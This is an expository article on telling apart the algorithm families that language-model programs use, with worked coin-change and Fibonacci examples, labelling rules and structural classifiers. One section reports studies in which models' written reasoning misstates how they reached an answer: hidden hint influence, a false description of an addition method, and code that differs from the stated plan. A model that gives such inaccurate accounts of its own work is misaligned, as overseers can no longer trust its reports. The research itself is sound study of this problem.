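# Identifying which algorithm a model chose: programming problems with several valid solutions

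## What a solution route is, and why passing tests does not show it

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for computing a result, and many programming problems have several that work. When a large language model (an AI system such as Claude or GPT that produces text and code) answers such a problem, it writes a program that uses one of them. The usual check is to run the program and compare its outputs with known answers. This shows whether the program works but not which method it uses, and the methods can differ enormously in speed and memory use.

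The Fibonacci numbers are a small example. The sequence begins 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and every number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A programmer can turn that definition directly into code by writing a function that finds the nth number, F(n), by calling itself to get F(n−1) and F(n−2) and adding the results. This method, called naive recursion, returns the right answer, but nearly all of its work is redundant because it computes the same small Fibonacci numbers over and over. *Dynamic Programming*, a set of University of Illinois lecture notes, gives the exact number of calls as 2F(n+1) − 1, which is 21,891 for n = 20 and about 48 million for n = 36.

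A program that stores each result in a table and looks it up when needed computes the nth Fibonacci number, F(n), in about n additions. Matrix exponentiation is faster still. Multiplying a pair of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers by a certain 2×2 matrix (a grid of numbers) moves the pair one place along the sequence, so multiplying by the nth power of the matrix moves it n places. For n = 1,000, repeated squaring computes that power in fewer than twenty matrix multiplications, while the table needs roughly a thousand additions. The advantage shrinks when the length of the numbers is taken into account. F(n) has about 2n/3 binary digits, so just writing it down takes time proportional to n. According to the notes, the matrix method takes roughly n log n basic steps in total, and the table takes roughly n².

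All three programs return the same outputs, but they differ in their *route*, the algorithm a program uses to reach its answer. Two programmers will rarely write the same table-filling loop character for character, so an *algorithm family* groups the implementations that count as the same route for a given problem. A *route label* is the family that a stated procedure assigns to one program. A *multi-route problem* is a programming problem that at least two families solve correctly within its stated limits.

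*The Invisible Lottery* (Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026) reports experiments on eleven such problems, including searching for a word in a text and finding the shortest path through a network. It lists five families for Fibonacci. The table compares them in big-O notation, which describes how time or memory grows with the input size n and ignores constant factors. An O(n) program takes about twice as long when n doubles, and an O(n²) program takes about four times as long. O(1) means that the time or memory needed stays the same however large n gets.

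| Family | How it gets F(n) | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive recursion | Calls itself for both smaller numbers and stores nothing | O(2ⁿ) | O(n) |
| Memoised recursion | Makes the same calls but stores each result for reuse | O(n) | O(n) |
| Bottom-up table | Fills a table in a loop, from the smallest number upward | O(n) | O(n) |
| Two running values | Loops in the same way but keeps only the last two numbers | O(n) | O(1) |
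| Matrix exponentiation | Raises a 2×2 matrix to the nth power by repeated squaring | O(log n) | O(1) |

These times count arithmetic operations and ignore the length of the numbers. Big-O gives only an upper limit, and the 2ⁿ for naive recursion is a loose one, since the work grows by a factor of about 1.618 each time n goes up by one.

### Terms for methods and for programs

Dynamic programming means splitting a problem into smaller problems of the same kind, solving each once, and storing the answers for reuse. The University of Illinois notes describe it as "recursion without repetition". Its two standard forms are memoised recursion and the bottom-up table.

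A greedy method takes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. If the task is to pay 6 with as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4, it takes the 4 first and ends up with three coins (4, 1, 1), although two are enough (3, 3). With coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 25, the same method always uses the fewest coins possible. Greedy programs are short and fast, but they give wrong answers on most optimisation problems.

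Breadth-first and depth-first search are two ways of exploring a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. Breadth-first search visits every point one link from the start, then every point two links away, and so on. It therefore first reaches each point by a path with the fewest possible links. Depth-first search follows one chain of links as far as it goes, then backs up to the most recent branch it hasn't tried.

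A closed-form solution is a formula that gives the answer without working through the smaller cases. For example, the sum of the numbers from 1 to n is n(n+1)/2. Fibonacci numbers also have a closed form, called Binet's formula. *Introduction to Dynamic Programming* (University of Illinois, 2024) states it as F(n) = (φⁿ − (1−φ)ⁿ)/√5, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618.

An abstract syntax tree (AST) is the tree of loops, calls, assignments and expressions that a parser builds from source code. A loop becomes a node with its condition on one branch and its body on another. The tree omits spacing and comments. An execution trace is the recorded sequence of steps or values that a program produces as it runs. For example, a program that halves a number until it is odd has the trace 12, 6, 3 on the input 12.

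### What pass@k counts

The standard score for code generation is pass@k. A researcher has a model write k programs for a problem, runs each against the problem's tests, and counts the problem as solved if at least one program passes them all. The score is the expected share of problems solved, and pass@1 is the success rate of single attempts.

This score counts every program as a pass or a fail, and all passing programs count the same because the tests check only outputs. That is reasonable for a measure of correctness, but the score doesn't show which route a program took. Narula and colleagues show this on HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems. One problem is to find all the prime numbers below a limit. When the prompt stressed performance, Claude used the sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out multiples, in all five runs. When the prompt stressed readability, it used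 trial division, which tests each candidate for divisors, in all five. Pass@1 was a perfect 1.0 under both prompts.

Tests can catch a slow route if they use large enough inputs and set a time limit, but they often do neither. A Fibonacci test that stops at n = 20 cannot distinguish naive recursion from any other route. Narula and colleagues added two stress tests, one that requires the 36th Fibonacci number within a second and another that uses a lopsided tree 2,000 levels deep. Of 2,775 naive recursive programs, 735 hit these limits. A harder test of this kind still gives only a pass or fail for each program, so it can rule out the slowest family but cannot distinguish the other four from each other.

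### Written reasoning as evidence of the route

Reading what the model wrote about its method would be much easier. Most current models produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written before the answer, and many will explain their code on request. Researchers call such text faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it is often unfaithful, though how often depends a lot on the task and on who is measuring.

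Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides the case closest to algorithm choice. It traces the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model adds 36 and 59. Two paths ran in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This is one fairly small model doing one sum, and the explanation came afterwards, but it shows that a plausible account of a method can be false.

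Much of the other evidence comes from planting an influence and seeing whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave twelve reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In 10,506 cases a model followed the hint to a wrong answer, and in 11.8% of those it did not acknowledge the hint in either its reasoning or its answer. A reader who saw only the answer text would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which reordering the answer options cut accuracy by up to 36%, while the models' explanations never mentioned the order. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, since two automatic classifiers in *Lie to Me* (2026) gave faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6% for the same outputs.

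Reasoning looks less faithful in code generation than in most other tasks in *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), which inserted flawed reasoning into the thinking of twelve open models. An output counted as faithful if the model's position stayed coherent from reasoning to answer, both with and without the insertion, and if the inserted text changed something. Overall, 49.7% of cases failed, compared with 76% in code generation. The result shows that models tend to follow bad reasoning with a good program without mentioning the change, which would give a reader of the reasoning the wrong idea of the program. It does not show that models misreport their algorithm three times out of four, because contradictions were comparatively rare without the inserted reasoning, and the "position" for code was whether the solution was correct, regardless of its method.

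There is also evidence that a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step of a model's reasoning, cut off the rest, and made the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, numerical errors carried through to the answer 3.9% of the time on school-level word problems and 64.5% of the time on harder multi-step arithmetic. So the answer depended on the written steps in the hard tasks but mostly not in the easy ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues with a similar conclusion, that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Jia and Mu did not test programming. If their pattern carries over, a written plan would be the weakest evidence of the route on the textbook problems that have the best-known alternative solutions.

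Fewer studies compare reasoning directly with code. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, had four small models write C++ functions, each with a few steps of reasoning. Among functions whose reasoning mentioned a check, such as testing for an empty input, half or more contained no check that the researchers' pattern test could recognise. The pattern test is crude, the models have at most 3 billion parameters, and a safety check isn't an algorithm. Still, Mahmud and colleagues conclude that reasoning should be compared with the code before it is trusted. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) uses the term "claim-implementation mismatch" for cases where the reasoning describes one approach and the code uses another.

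The submitted program is firmer evidence than the model's explanation because the program produced the output. If it fills a table, the answer came from filling a table, even if the model describes a different method. Anyone can read the program, run it on new inputs and record its steps.

That holds only for the method delivered. A model may have worked through brute force and a greedy rule before settling on dynamic programming, or it may have reproduced a memorised solution without considering alternatives, and the finished program can look identical in both cases. The route is a property of the program and does not describe the computation inside the model that wrote it.

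### When two programs use the same algorithm

Labelling routes requires deciding when two different programs count as the same algorithm. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, points out that computing the same function is too coarse a criterion, because it groups an efficient algorithm with an exhaustive search that would take impractically long to run. Requiring identical text is too strict, because adding a comment would then create a new algorithm.

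*When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that there is no precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore had posed finding one as a problem for the twenty-first century. The paper's main example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder, while Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly. Starting from 30 and 7, subtraction passes through 23, 16 and 9 before reaching the 2 that division finds in one step. Subtraction is slower, but a child who cannot yet divide could carry it out. Most mathematicians would still call both versions "the Euclidean algorithm".

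Whether two programs use the same algorithm also depends on why someone is asking. An engineer working with a small device may treat them as different algorithms because they use different amounts of memory, while a mathematician who wants the idea for a proof won't care. Even for one person with one purpose, the question is hard to settle because small differences add up. Quicksort sorts a list by picking one element, the pivot, splitting the rest into smaller and larger elements, and repeating on each part. A common variant takes the median of three elements as the first pivot. Using five or seven elements instead changes nothing essential. But if the sample grows to include the whole list, finding the median is practically as hard as the sorting itself, so hardly anyone would still call it quicksort. Each program in this series counts as the same algorithm as the next, but the first and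 last count as different, so no division into separate families can match these judgments.

This argument rests on examples, so it leaves room for a definition. Dowek (2023), in *Execution traces and reduction sequences*, builds on an idea of Gurevich's and defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces. The definition is exact, but it requires deciding how finely to record the steps. For example, take a program that halves a number until it is odd. On the input 12, recording every small operation gives 12, 12, 12, 6, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3, 3, while a coarser record gives 12, 6, 3. Dowek accepts both and concludes that one program expresses several algorithms, depending on the level of detail recorded.

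A general mechanical test is also out of reach. A classical result shows that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. Doubrovinski defines a distance between two programs that compute the same function, based on how complex the rules for rewriting one into the other must be. He proves that for any function with infinitely many valid inputs, no procedure can even approximate this distance. The theorem applies only to his distance, but it suggests that replacing a yes-or-no question with a sliding scale does not avoid the difficulty.

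Route labels can still be useful. A researcher with one problem and a short list of families needs only a rule for sorting programs into that list, but the results depend heavily on how the list defines a family. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) labels programs with 13 broad paradigms, 64 techniques and 22 data structures. It applies these labels to 7,623 pairs of human solutions, one pair per problem, that earlier filtering had picked out as different. The paradigms differed in 3,276 pairs. Of the rest, 2,000 differed in technique and perhaps data structure, 1,672 differed only in data structure, and 675 got identical labels. If families were defined by paradigm alone, 57% of these "different" pairs would share a route. Jangra and Muresan also had six AI models rate 100 pairs, and traced the models' disagreement to where each one set the boundary between similar and distinct.

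For Fibonacci, Narula and colleagues count memoised recursion and the bottom-up table as two families. Their source code is clearly different, since one is a function that calls itself and the other is a loop. But according to the University of Illinois notes, the memoised version also fills its array from the bottom up, storing F(2), then F(3), and so on to F(n). There are therefore two routes if we compare syntax trees, but only one if we compare the order in which values are stored. Either count is defensible if the list of families is given with it.

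## Choosing problems and listing their valid routes

Preparing a problem for a study of routes takes five steps. The researcher confirms that at least two families solve it correctly, sets input limits under which all of them finish, turns anything that will vary later into a function argument, decides how to treat library calls, and writes down the families with rules for classifying borderline programs. These steps should be finished before any model output is collected, because a researcher who has already seen the programs can easily, without meaning to, draw the boundaries between families where they make two models look most alike or most different.

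### Four correct ways to make change

A good small example is making an amount with as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 5, 10 and 25. The coin values are a *promise*, a condition the problem statement guarantees about its inputs. For an amount of 68, the answer is seven coins (25, 25, 10, 5, 1, 1, 1).

A greedy program finds them by taking the largest coin that fits until nothing is left. A bottom-up program fills a table of C(a), the fewest coins that make the amount a. It starts from C(0) = 0 and works upward with this rule, ignoring coins larger than a:

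C(a) = 1 + min( C(a − 1), C(a − 5), C(a − 10), C(a − 25) )

Memoised recursion applies the same rule but starts from the target amount. To find C(68), it calls itself for 67, 63, 58 and 43, and stores each result. Breadth-first search treats the amounts as points in a graph and links each amount to those reachable by adding one coin. It finds every amount that one coin can make, then every amount that needs two, and reaches 68 in the seventh round.

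The table, the recursion and the search work for any set of coins that includes a 1. Greedy needs the promise, and a short proof shows that the promise is enough. A best solution never contains five 1s (one 5 is better), two 5s (one 10 is better), three 10s (a 25 and a 5 are better) or two 10s with a 5 (one 25 is better). The coins below 25 therefore add up to at most 24, so a best solution uses as many 25s as fit. The 1s and 5s together add up to at most 9, which settles the number of 10s, and the 1s add up to at most 4, which settles the number of 5s. The best solution is therefore the one that greedy picks.

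Without the promise, greedy is no longer a valid route, because it fails on some other sets of coins. Narula and colleagues include a coin task that takes the coin values as an argument, and list only bottom-up tables, memoised recursion and breadth-first search for it.

A proof is worth the effort because a wrong method can pass the tests. In *AlgoBench*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) altered known contest problems so that the original solutions no longer worked. One was a version of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Every sampled program passed the functional tests, but the programs chose items by value per unit of weight, a greedy rule that is not valid for this problem. When no proof is available, the next best check is to compare each family's reference program with brute force on many small inputs. Song and colleagues ran this check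 on 865 candidate problems and dropped 139 because their new reference solutions failed.

### Input limits, arguments and library calls

Contest organisers often use time limits to rule out slow methods. Kattis' *Problem Package Format*, the specification for problems on one contest platform, lists "Time Limit Exceeded" among the reasons for rejecting a program. A study of routes needs limits that slow methods can meet, because a tight limit removes the choice being studied. If the coin amount could be a trillion, a table would need a trillion entries while greedy would need four divisions. Every successful program would be greedy or something close to it, so we couldn't infer from the agreement what the models prefer. Song and colleagues raised the input limit of some problems in steps from 2,000 to 200,000. The success rate fell most between 10,000 and 50,000, where many O(N²) programs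 start to time out.

Recursion depth matters as well as running time. By default, Python stops a function that calls itself about 1,000 levels deep. A memoised coin program that tries the 1 coin first goes one level deeper for each unit of the amount, so it would crash at 5,000, although a table of 5,000 entries is trivial. On the lopsided tree that Narula and colleagues used as a stress test, 30% of recursive programs failed, compared with 19% of those that kept their own list of points to return to. All four coin families work if the amount is capped at 500. A cap of 20 would also allow recursion without memoisation, so the limit partly determines how many families there are.

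Anything the researcher may want to change later has to be an argument. If a function takes only the amount, the coin values will be written into its code, and nobody can run it on other coins to see whether it relies on the promise. The function should therefore take both the coins and the amount. However, a list of coins in the signature suggests that the list might change, which may make a model more likely to choose a general method, so all models should get the same signature. They should also get the input in the same format. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (2026) points out that a model may write a correct shortest-path program when the graph comes as a list of links but fail when the same graph comes as a grid. Its benchmark therefore poses 24 graph problems in four input formats.

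Researchers also need to decide how to treat library calls, because a single call can hide the whole algorithm. Narula and colleagues used a substring task, which asks where a word occurs in a text. Of the classified programs written without any added constraint, 45.7% used Python's built-in search, and the study put these in a separate family. A researcher could instead forbid library calls, but that changes the task. A call could also be labelled by the algorithm inside it, but a new version of the language can change that algorithm. In the coin problem, the likely library call is `lru_cache`, a line that makes Python store a function's results. It supplies only the storage, and the program still contains the recursion, so "memoised recursion" is a fair label.

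### Rules for borderline programs

The coin problem produces several disputes, and a written rule for each one ensures that similar programs get the same label. Greedy doesn't have to subtract one coin at a time, because division gives the number of each coin directly. Written out in full for an amount n, with ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down and "mod" for the remainder, the answer is

⌊n/25⌋ + ⌊(n mod 25)/10⌋ + ⌊((n mod 25) mod 10)/5⌋ + (n mod 5)

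For 68 this is 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 7. Each term is the number of times the greedy algorithm takes a particular coin, and the expression is correct only because the greedy algorithm is correct. The program looks like a closed-form solution because it has no loop and makes no visible choice, but a sensible rule puts it in the greedy family, perhaps with a note that it uses division.

It is harder to decide whether top-down and bottom-up dynamic programming, as in the Fibonacci programs, are separate routes. Narula and colleagues separate them, but Jangra and Muresan instructed their AI judges to treat iterative and recursive versions of the same dynamic program as only a "variation". It is safer to label them separately and merge them in the analysis if the question calls for it, because splitting a merged label later would mean labelling the programs again.

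The boundary between dynamic programming and greedy methods is blurred for a deeper reason, which is that some greedy algorithms are simplified dynamic programs. van Melkebeek (2026), in *From Dynamic Programs to Greedy Algorithms*, derives several of them this way. One of his examples is choosing meetings that don't overlap so that their total value is as high as possible. Sort the meetings by start time, let v(i) be the value of meeting i, and let next(i) be the first meeting that starts once meeting i has ended. The best total from meeting i onward is then

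OPT(i) = max( OPT(i + 1), v(i) + OPT(next(i)) )

The program either skips meeting i or attends it, and keeps the better result. If every meeting has value 1, substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives OPT(i) = 1 + the largest OPT(next(j)) among all meetings j from i onward. Starting later can never help, because fewer meetings remain, so the best j is the one with the earliest next(j), which is the meeting that finishes first. Always choosing that meeting is the standard greedy rule, so the program no longer needs to compare alternatives.

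The promise about the coins has the same effect. The smallest of the four terms in the rule for C(a) is always the one for the largest coin that fits, so a program can compute that term alone. If it also stores every result in a table, it looks like dynamic programming but picks coins greedily. Van Melkebeek's definitions suggest labeling it greedy, regardless of what it stores. Under those definitions, a dynamic program works out all the options for a decision and keeps the best, while a greedy algorithm picks one option without working out the others.

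Breadth-first search can also resemble the dynamic programming table. A program might keep the set of amounts that k coins can make and build the next set from it, without using a queue. This program counts as search if the rule defines search as proceeding by number of coins and dynamic programming as proceeding by amount.

Some programs combine methods, so the researcher needs a rule for choosing which method to label them by. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* assigns each algorithm to one domain by the kind of problem it classically solves, so a program that parses expressions counts as parsing even if it memoises internally. The list also needs a label for correct methods that nobody foresaw. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), annotators judge models' written solution plans and mark each correct algorithm as the same as the official one or different from it. The paper's example of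 a difference is using a greedy algorithm instead of dynamic programming. If an unforeseen method turns up often, the researcher can add a family for it and relabel all the programs under the new list.

### Paradigm, technique and data structure

Jangra and Muresan's scheme has three kinds of label, each at a different level of detail. A paradigm is a broad strategy such as greedy choice, a technique is a more specific method, and a data structure is the form in which the program stores its values. Under their instructions, the same structure counts as a data structure when the program only stores values in it, and as a technique when the algorithm depends on its special operations.

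Six coin programs might get these labels:

| Program | Paradigm | Technique | Main data structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the largest coin repeatedly | Greedy | Largest coin first | None |
| Divides by each coin in turn | Greedy | Largest coin first | None |
| Fills a table from 0 upward | Dynamic programming | Bottom-up | Array |
| Recursion, results in an array | Dynamic programming | Top-down | Array |
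| Recursion, results in a dictionary | Dynamic programming | Top-down | Hash table |
| Searches over amounts | Graph search | Breadth-first | Queue |

There are three routes if only the paradigm counts, four if the technique counts too, and five if the data structure also counts. A model that alternates between tables and recursion appears to use the same route every time if only the paradigm counts, but two routes equally often if the technique counts too.

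The level of detail in the algorithm labels can change a result a lot. Narula and colleagues asked models for a named algorithm in 120 runs and checked whether the program used it. Only 73 programs passed when the labels had to match exactly, but 118 passed when the check also accepted broader and narrower names for the same method, such as "dynamic programming" for a bottom-up table.

Mixing levels of detail in one list causes similar trouble. The tags in *Idea First, Code Later* include paradigms, such as greedy and dynamic programming, alongside Dijkstra's algorithm, a specific method usually classed as greedy. The overlap does little harm there because annotators may pick several tags. A study that gives each program one label should keep all the labels for a problem at the same level. Paradigms suit questions about a solution's main idea, while questions about memory use may need labels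 for data structures.

### Four more problems

A model's habits on the coin problem may not carry over to other tasks. The four problems below involve graphs, ordering, lists and counting. V is the number of points in a graph and E is the number of links. The limits are cautious for Python.

| Problem | Promise and limits | Valid families |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest links between two points | All links have length 1; up to 200 points and 1,000 links | Breadth-first search, O(V + E); Dijkstra, O((V + E) log V); Bellman–Ford, O(VE) |
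| Topological sorting | No cycles; up to 200 tasks | Kahn's algorithm, O(V + E); depth-first search, O(V + E) |
| Maximum subarray | At least one number; up to 2,000 numbers | All start and end points, O(n²); divide and conquer, O(n log n); Kadane's algorithm, O(n); prefix sums, O(n) |
| Counting spanning trees | Connected graph; up to 7 points | Listing sets of links, exponential; deletion–contraction, exponential; determinant, O(V³) |

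For **shortest paths**, Dijkstra's algorithm repeatedly picks the nearest point it hasn't finished with, using a priority queue, which always returns its smallest item. Bellman–Ford repeatedly goes through all the links, shortening any path it can. When every link has length 1, Dijkstra's algorithm handles points in order of distance, just as breadth-first search does, so the boundary rule has to classify programs as Dijkstra if they use a priority queue and as breadth-first search if they use an ordinary one. In the version used by Narula and colleagues, 94.1% of the classified programs written without an added constraint used Dijkstra and the rest used breadth-first search, although breadth-first search takes less computation when all links have the same length.

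**Topological sorting** puts tasks in an order where each comes after its prerequisites. Kahn's algorithm repeatedly picks a task whose prerequisites have all been placed. The depth-first version follows each chain of dependent tasks to its end, records each task after all the tasks that depend on it, and then reverses the list. The two often produce different orders that are equally correct, so the test has to accept any valid order. Requiring the alphabetically first order would make the answer unique, but it would favour Kahn's algorithm with a priority queue and rule out the ordinary depth-first version. Both basic algorithms run in linear time, so the problem is useful for checking whether a labelling method depends on speed.

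The **maximum subarray** problem is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. For 2, −5, 4, −1, 3, −6, the answer is 4 − 1 + 3 = 6. Kadane's algorithm moves along the list and keeps the best sum that ends at the current number, which is either that number alone or that number added to the previous best. Divide and conquer solves each half of the list and then checks the sums that cross the middle. The prefix-sum method keeps a running total from the start and subtracts the lowest total seen so far. That difference is the value Kadane's algorithm stores, so anyone listing the valid routes must state whether the two methods count as one family. They must also state whether Kadane's algorithm counts as dynamic programming, as its equation suggests, or greedy, as code that drops a negative total may suggest. If the limit were 200 numbers instead of 2,000, a cubic program that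 adds up every run from scratch would also be feasible.

A **spanning tree** is a set of links that connects all the points of a graph without forming a loop. Four points that are all linked to each other have 16 of them. For a graph with V points, a program can try every set of V − 1 links and count those that work, which means checking 54,264 sets for seven fully linked points. Deletion–contraction picks one link and adds the number of trees without it to the number with it, merging the link's two ends in the second case. The determinant method, based on Kirchhoff's theorem, builds a grid with each point's number of links on the diagonal and −1 wherever two points share a link. It then removes one row and the matching column and takes the determinant, a single number computed from a square grid. If the problem statement guaranteed that every pair of points has a link, the formula V^(V−2)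 would be a fourth valid family. Whether a program computes the determinant with a library call or its own code is best left out of the family label here, because the theorem is the main idea either way.

### Topic tags and famous problems

Many problems in contest archives carry tags such as "dp" and "greedy", but these tags are unreliable as route labels because they describe problems rather than individual solutions. *Predicting Tags For Programming Tasks by Combining Textual And Source Code Data* (2023) notes that a problem may have several solutions, and that some of its tags may be irrelevant to any given one.

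On Codeforces, a large contest site, a problem's writer assigns its tags, and highly rated contestants who have solved it can edit them, according to *Predicting Algorithm Classes for Programming Word Problems* (2019). The 4,019 Codeforces problems in that dataset have 2.24 tags on average. Two tags may refer to alternative routes or to parts of one route. The user NotStack asked on the site's forum which it was, and someone replied that the tags are only suggestions, as one solution may use greedy and another dynamic programming. Another user, Mindeveloped, examined the tags on one graph problem. "Sortings" seemed to refer to a minor step, and "binary search" to a method too slow for this version of the problem, though a commenter thought the "binary search" tag could refer to a different, valid solution. Someone later added "dfs and similar", for which Mindeveloped knew of no reasonable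 solution.

Narrower tags help only partly. Li and Mooney (2025), in *AlgoSimBench*, judged the tags on contest sites too general to capture a solution strategy. They collected 1,317 problems with 231 finer tags, such as "longest increasing subsequence" where a site might only have "dynamic programming". From these they built 402 multiple-choice questions, each of which shows a problem and asks which of four others needs similar algorithms. The three wrong options resemble the problem in wording. Seven models averaged 50.4% when they saw the problem statements and 66.5% when they saw correct solution programs instead. The models are old, but the gap fits the idea that programs reveal the algorithm better than statements do. However, the finer tags are still assigned to the problem, so the coin task would have the same tags whether a model solved it with a table or greedily.

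Tags are still useful for finding candidates, and so are the correct human solutions in an archive, which Jangra and Muresan used as the source of their pairs. The researcher then has to confirm each family separately.

Another drawback of famous problems is that models have probably seen their published solutions in training. Song and colleagues found that, among wrong programs for altered problems, 19.2% of GPT-5.4's and 12.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's reused the original problem's algorithm. When the prompt also included the most similar original problem, the shares rose to 27.5% and 17.7%. This reuse was visible because the old algorithm failed, but on a multi-route problem the published route is correct, so reusing it causes no failure that would reveal the reuse.

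One remedy is to vary how well known the problems are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) does this with Project Euler, a numbered series of mathematical programming problems whose early entries are discussed much more widely online than the later ones. For the coin problem, a researcher could add a version about filling a tank with 1-, 5-, 10- and 25-litre containers, which has the same valid routes but no longer directly suggests the textbook answer. If a model uses a table for the coins and greedy choice for the tank, its route depends at least partly on recognising the problem.

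## Labelling the route from the structure of the code

A person can sort a few dozen programs into families by hand, but Narula and colleagues collected more than 46,000. At that scale, researchers need a structural classifier, a program that reads source code without running it and looks for features that distinguish the families.

### From source code to a label

The classifier first parses the program into a syntax tree. The tree leaves out comments, which helps because a comment can mention an algorithm the program doesn't use. But it keeps text strings, including docstrings (the descriptions Python programmers put at the top of a function), so the classifier has to delete those.

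It then goes through the tree and records features. A function that calls itself is recursive. A loop inside another loop has a nesting depth of two. A cache appears as the `lru_cache` decorator, or as a dictionary that the function checks before computing anything. A queue is a list that the program adds to at one end and takes from at the other. A heap, the usual structure behind a priority queue, appears as calls to Python's `heapq` library. A table update sets one entry of an array using other entries of the same array.

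Each feature adds points to the family it is typical of, and the family with the most points becomes the label. If no family reaches a set threshold, the label is "unknown". For the coin problem, a simple classifier might award these points:

| Feature | Family | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Array entry computed from earlier entries | Bottom-up table | 0.6 |
| Loop over amounts containing a loop over coins | Bottom-up table | 0.4 |
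| Function calls itself | Memoised recursion | 0.5 |
| Cache | Memoised recursion | 0.5 |
| Remaining amount replaced by a smaller one | Greedy | 0.6 |
| Coins tried from largest to smallest | Greedy | 0.4 |
| Queue of amounts | Breadth-first search | 0.6 |
| Record of amounts already visited | Breadth-first search | 0.4 |

Here is one correct solution:

```python
def fewest(coins, amount):
    best = [0] + [amount + 1] * amount
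    for a in range(1, amount + 1):
        for c in coins:
            if c <= a:
                best[a] = min(best[a], best[a - c] + 1)
    return best[amount]
```

The outer loop runs over amounts and the inner loop over coins, which gives 0.4 points to the bottom-up table. The innermost line updates `best[a]` using `best[a - c]`, which adds 0.6. No other family gets any points, so the label is "bottom-up table" with a score of 1.0.

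The second solution is harder for a careless classifier:

```python
def fewest(coins, amount):
    """Minimum number of coins, using DP."""
    dp = 0
    for c in sorted(coins, reverse=True):
        dp += amount // c
        amount %= c
    return dp
```

The classifier correctly labels this code "greedy". It finds a single loop that goes through the coins from largest to smallest (0.4) and replaces the amount with the remainder after division (0.6). The variable `dp` holds one number rather than an array, so there is no table update. A search for the letters "dp" would label the code dynamic programming, but the classifier deletes the docstring and ignores variable names.

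Two variations show where these rules fail. The first is the greedy formula without a loop:

```python
    return amount//25 + amount%25//10 + amount%25%10//5 + amount%5
```

This line never changes the amount and doesn't sort anything, so it scores zero and comes out as unknown, although it belongs in the greedy family. The second variation keeps the table but replaces the inner loop with a single line:

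```python
        best[a] = 1 + best[a - max(c for c in coins if c <= a)]
```

The classifier gives the bottom-up table 0.6 because the program updates a table. However, the program only tries the largest coin that fits, so it is greedy under van Melkebeek's definitions. The fix is to award those points only if the program compares several earlier entries and keeps the best. Such gaps are easy to close once noticed, so it helps to read a sample of programs by hand and adjust the rules before labelling the programs to be analysed.

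### How accurate a classifier can be

Narula and colleagues built a classifier of this kind, with separate patterns for each of their eleven tasks. It records loop types, recursion, nesting depth, and the use of stacks, queues, dictionaries and sets. It also checks for caching, imported libraries and built-in functions such as `sorted`. It labels a program unknown if no algorithm family reaches a confidence of 0.3.

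The classifier's labels agreed with the reference labels on 87% of a validation sample of 100 programs. Accuracy was about 95% for tree traversal, 90% for Fibonacci, topological sorting and shortest paths, and 82% for evaluating arithmetic expressions. These differences may not mean much, because 100 programs spread evenly over eleven tasks would be only about nine per task.

Most of the disagreements were between families with similar structure, such as top-down and bottom-up dynamic programming. This is a concern for the coin task, where these are two of the three listed families and the study gives no separate accuracy. A researcher who only needs the paradigm can merge the two, which removes this kind of error.

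Narula and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label 110 programs. Its label was identical to the classifier's in 80 cases. In 17 more, both labels were right but one was more specific, as with "dynamic programming" and "bottom-up table". Eight programs were ambiguous, and in the other five cases one label was clearly better. If the first two groups count as agreement, the two labellers agreed on 88% of the programs. Agreement with another imperfect labeller is weaker evidence than agreement with a careful human reader, since both labellers can make the same mistake.

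Their Fibonacci stress test suggests that some labels are less reliable than these figures imply. Naive recursion needs 48 million calls to compute the 36th number, which normally takes Python longer than the one second allowed, yet 407 of the 443 programs labelled as naive recursion passed. A memoised program needs only about 70 calls, but just 133 of the 265 programs with that label passed. We would expect roughly these results if the classifier often confused the two families, though a loosely enforced time limit or unrelated bugs could also have contributed.

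The share of programs left without a label rose from 5.2% at a threshold of 0.3 to 9.4% at 0.5 and 22.9% at 0.7. The three large effects of prompt wording that the study rechecked hardly changed with the threshold. For tree traversal, the largest shift between families stayed at 88.6 percentage points under all three thresholds, and for expression evaluation it fell from 65.7 to 62.8.

Unknown programs are a bigger problem when researchers compare models. The unknown share was 1.4% for DeepSeek-R1 70B and 20.7% for Devstral, another open model, which also had the lowest pass rate. Narula and colleagues exclude unknown programs when they calculate each family's share. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 are labelled as tables, 20 as recursive and 20 as unknown. The reported share of tables is 75%, but if all the unknown programs are recursive, the true share is 60%. Researchers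 should therefore report each model's unknown share alongside its route distribution.

### Programs that name one method and use another

Models often write long comments in their code, and these can mislead a classifier that uses them. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, ran into this problem while testing how well models count structures in drawings of graphs. In some experiments, the model wrote a Python program that contained the graph and printed the count. Most programs used one of three routes: a determinant, dynamic programming, or enumeration (generating the structures one by one and counting them).

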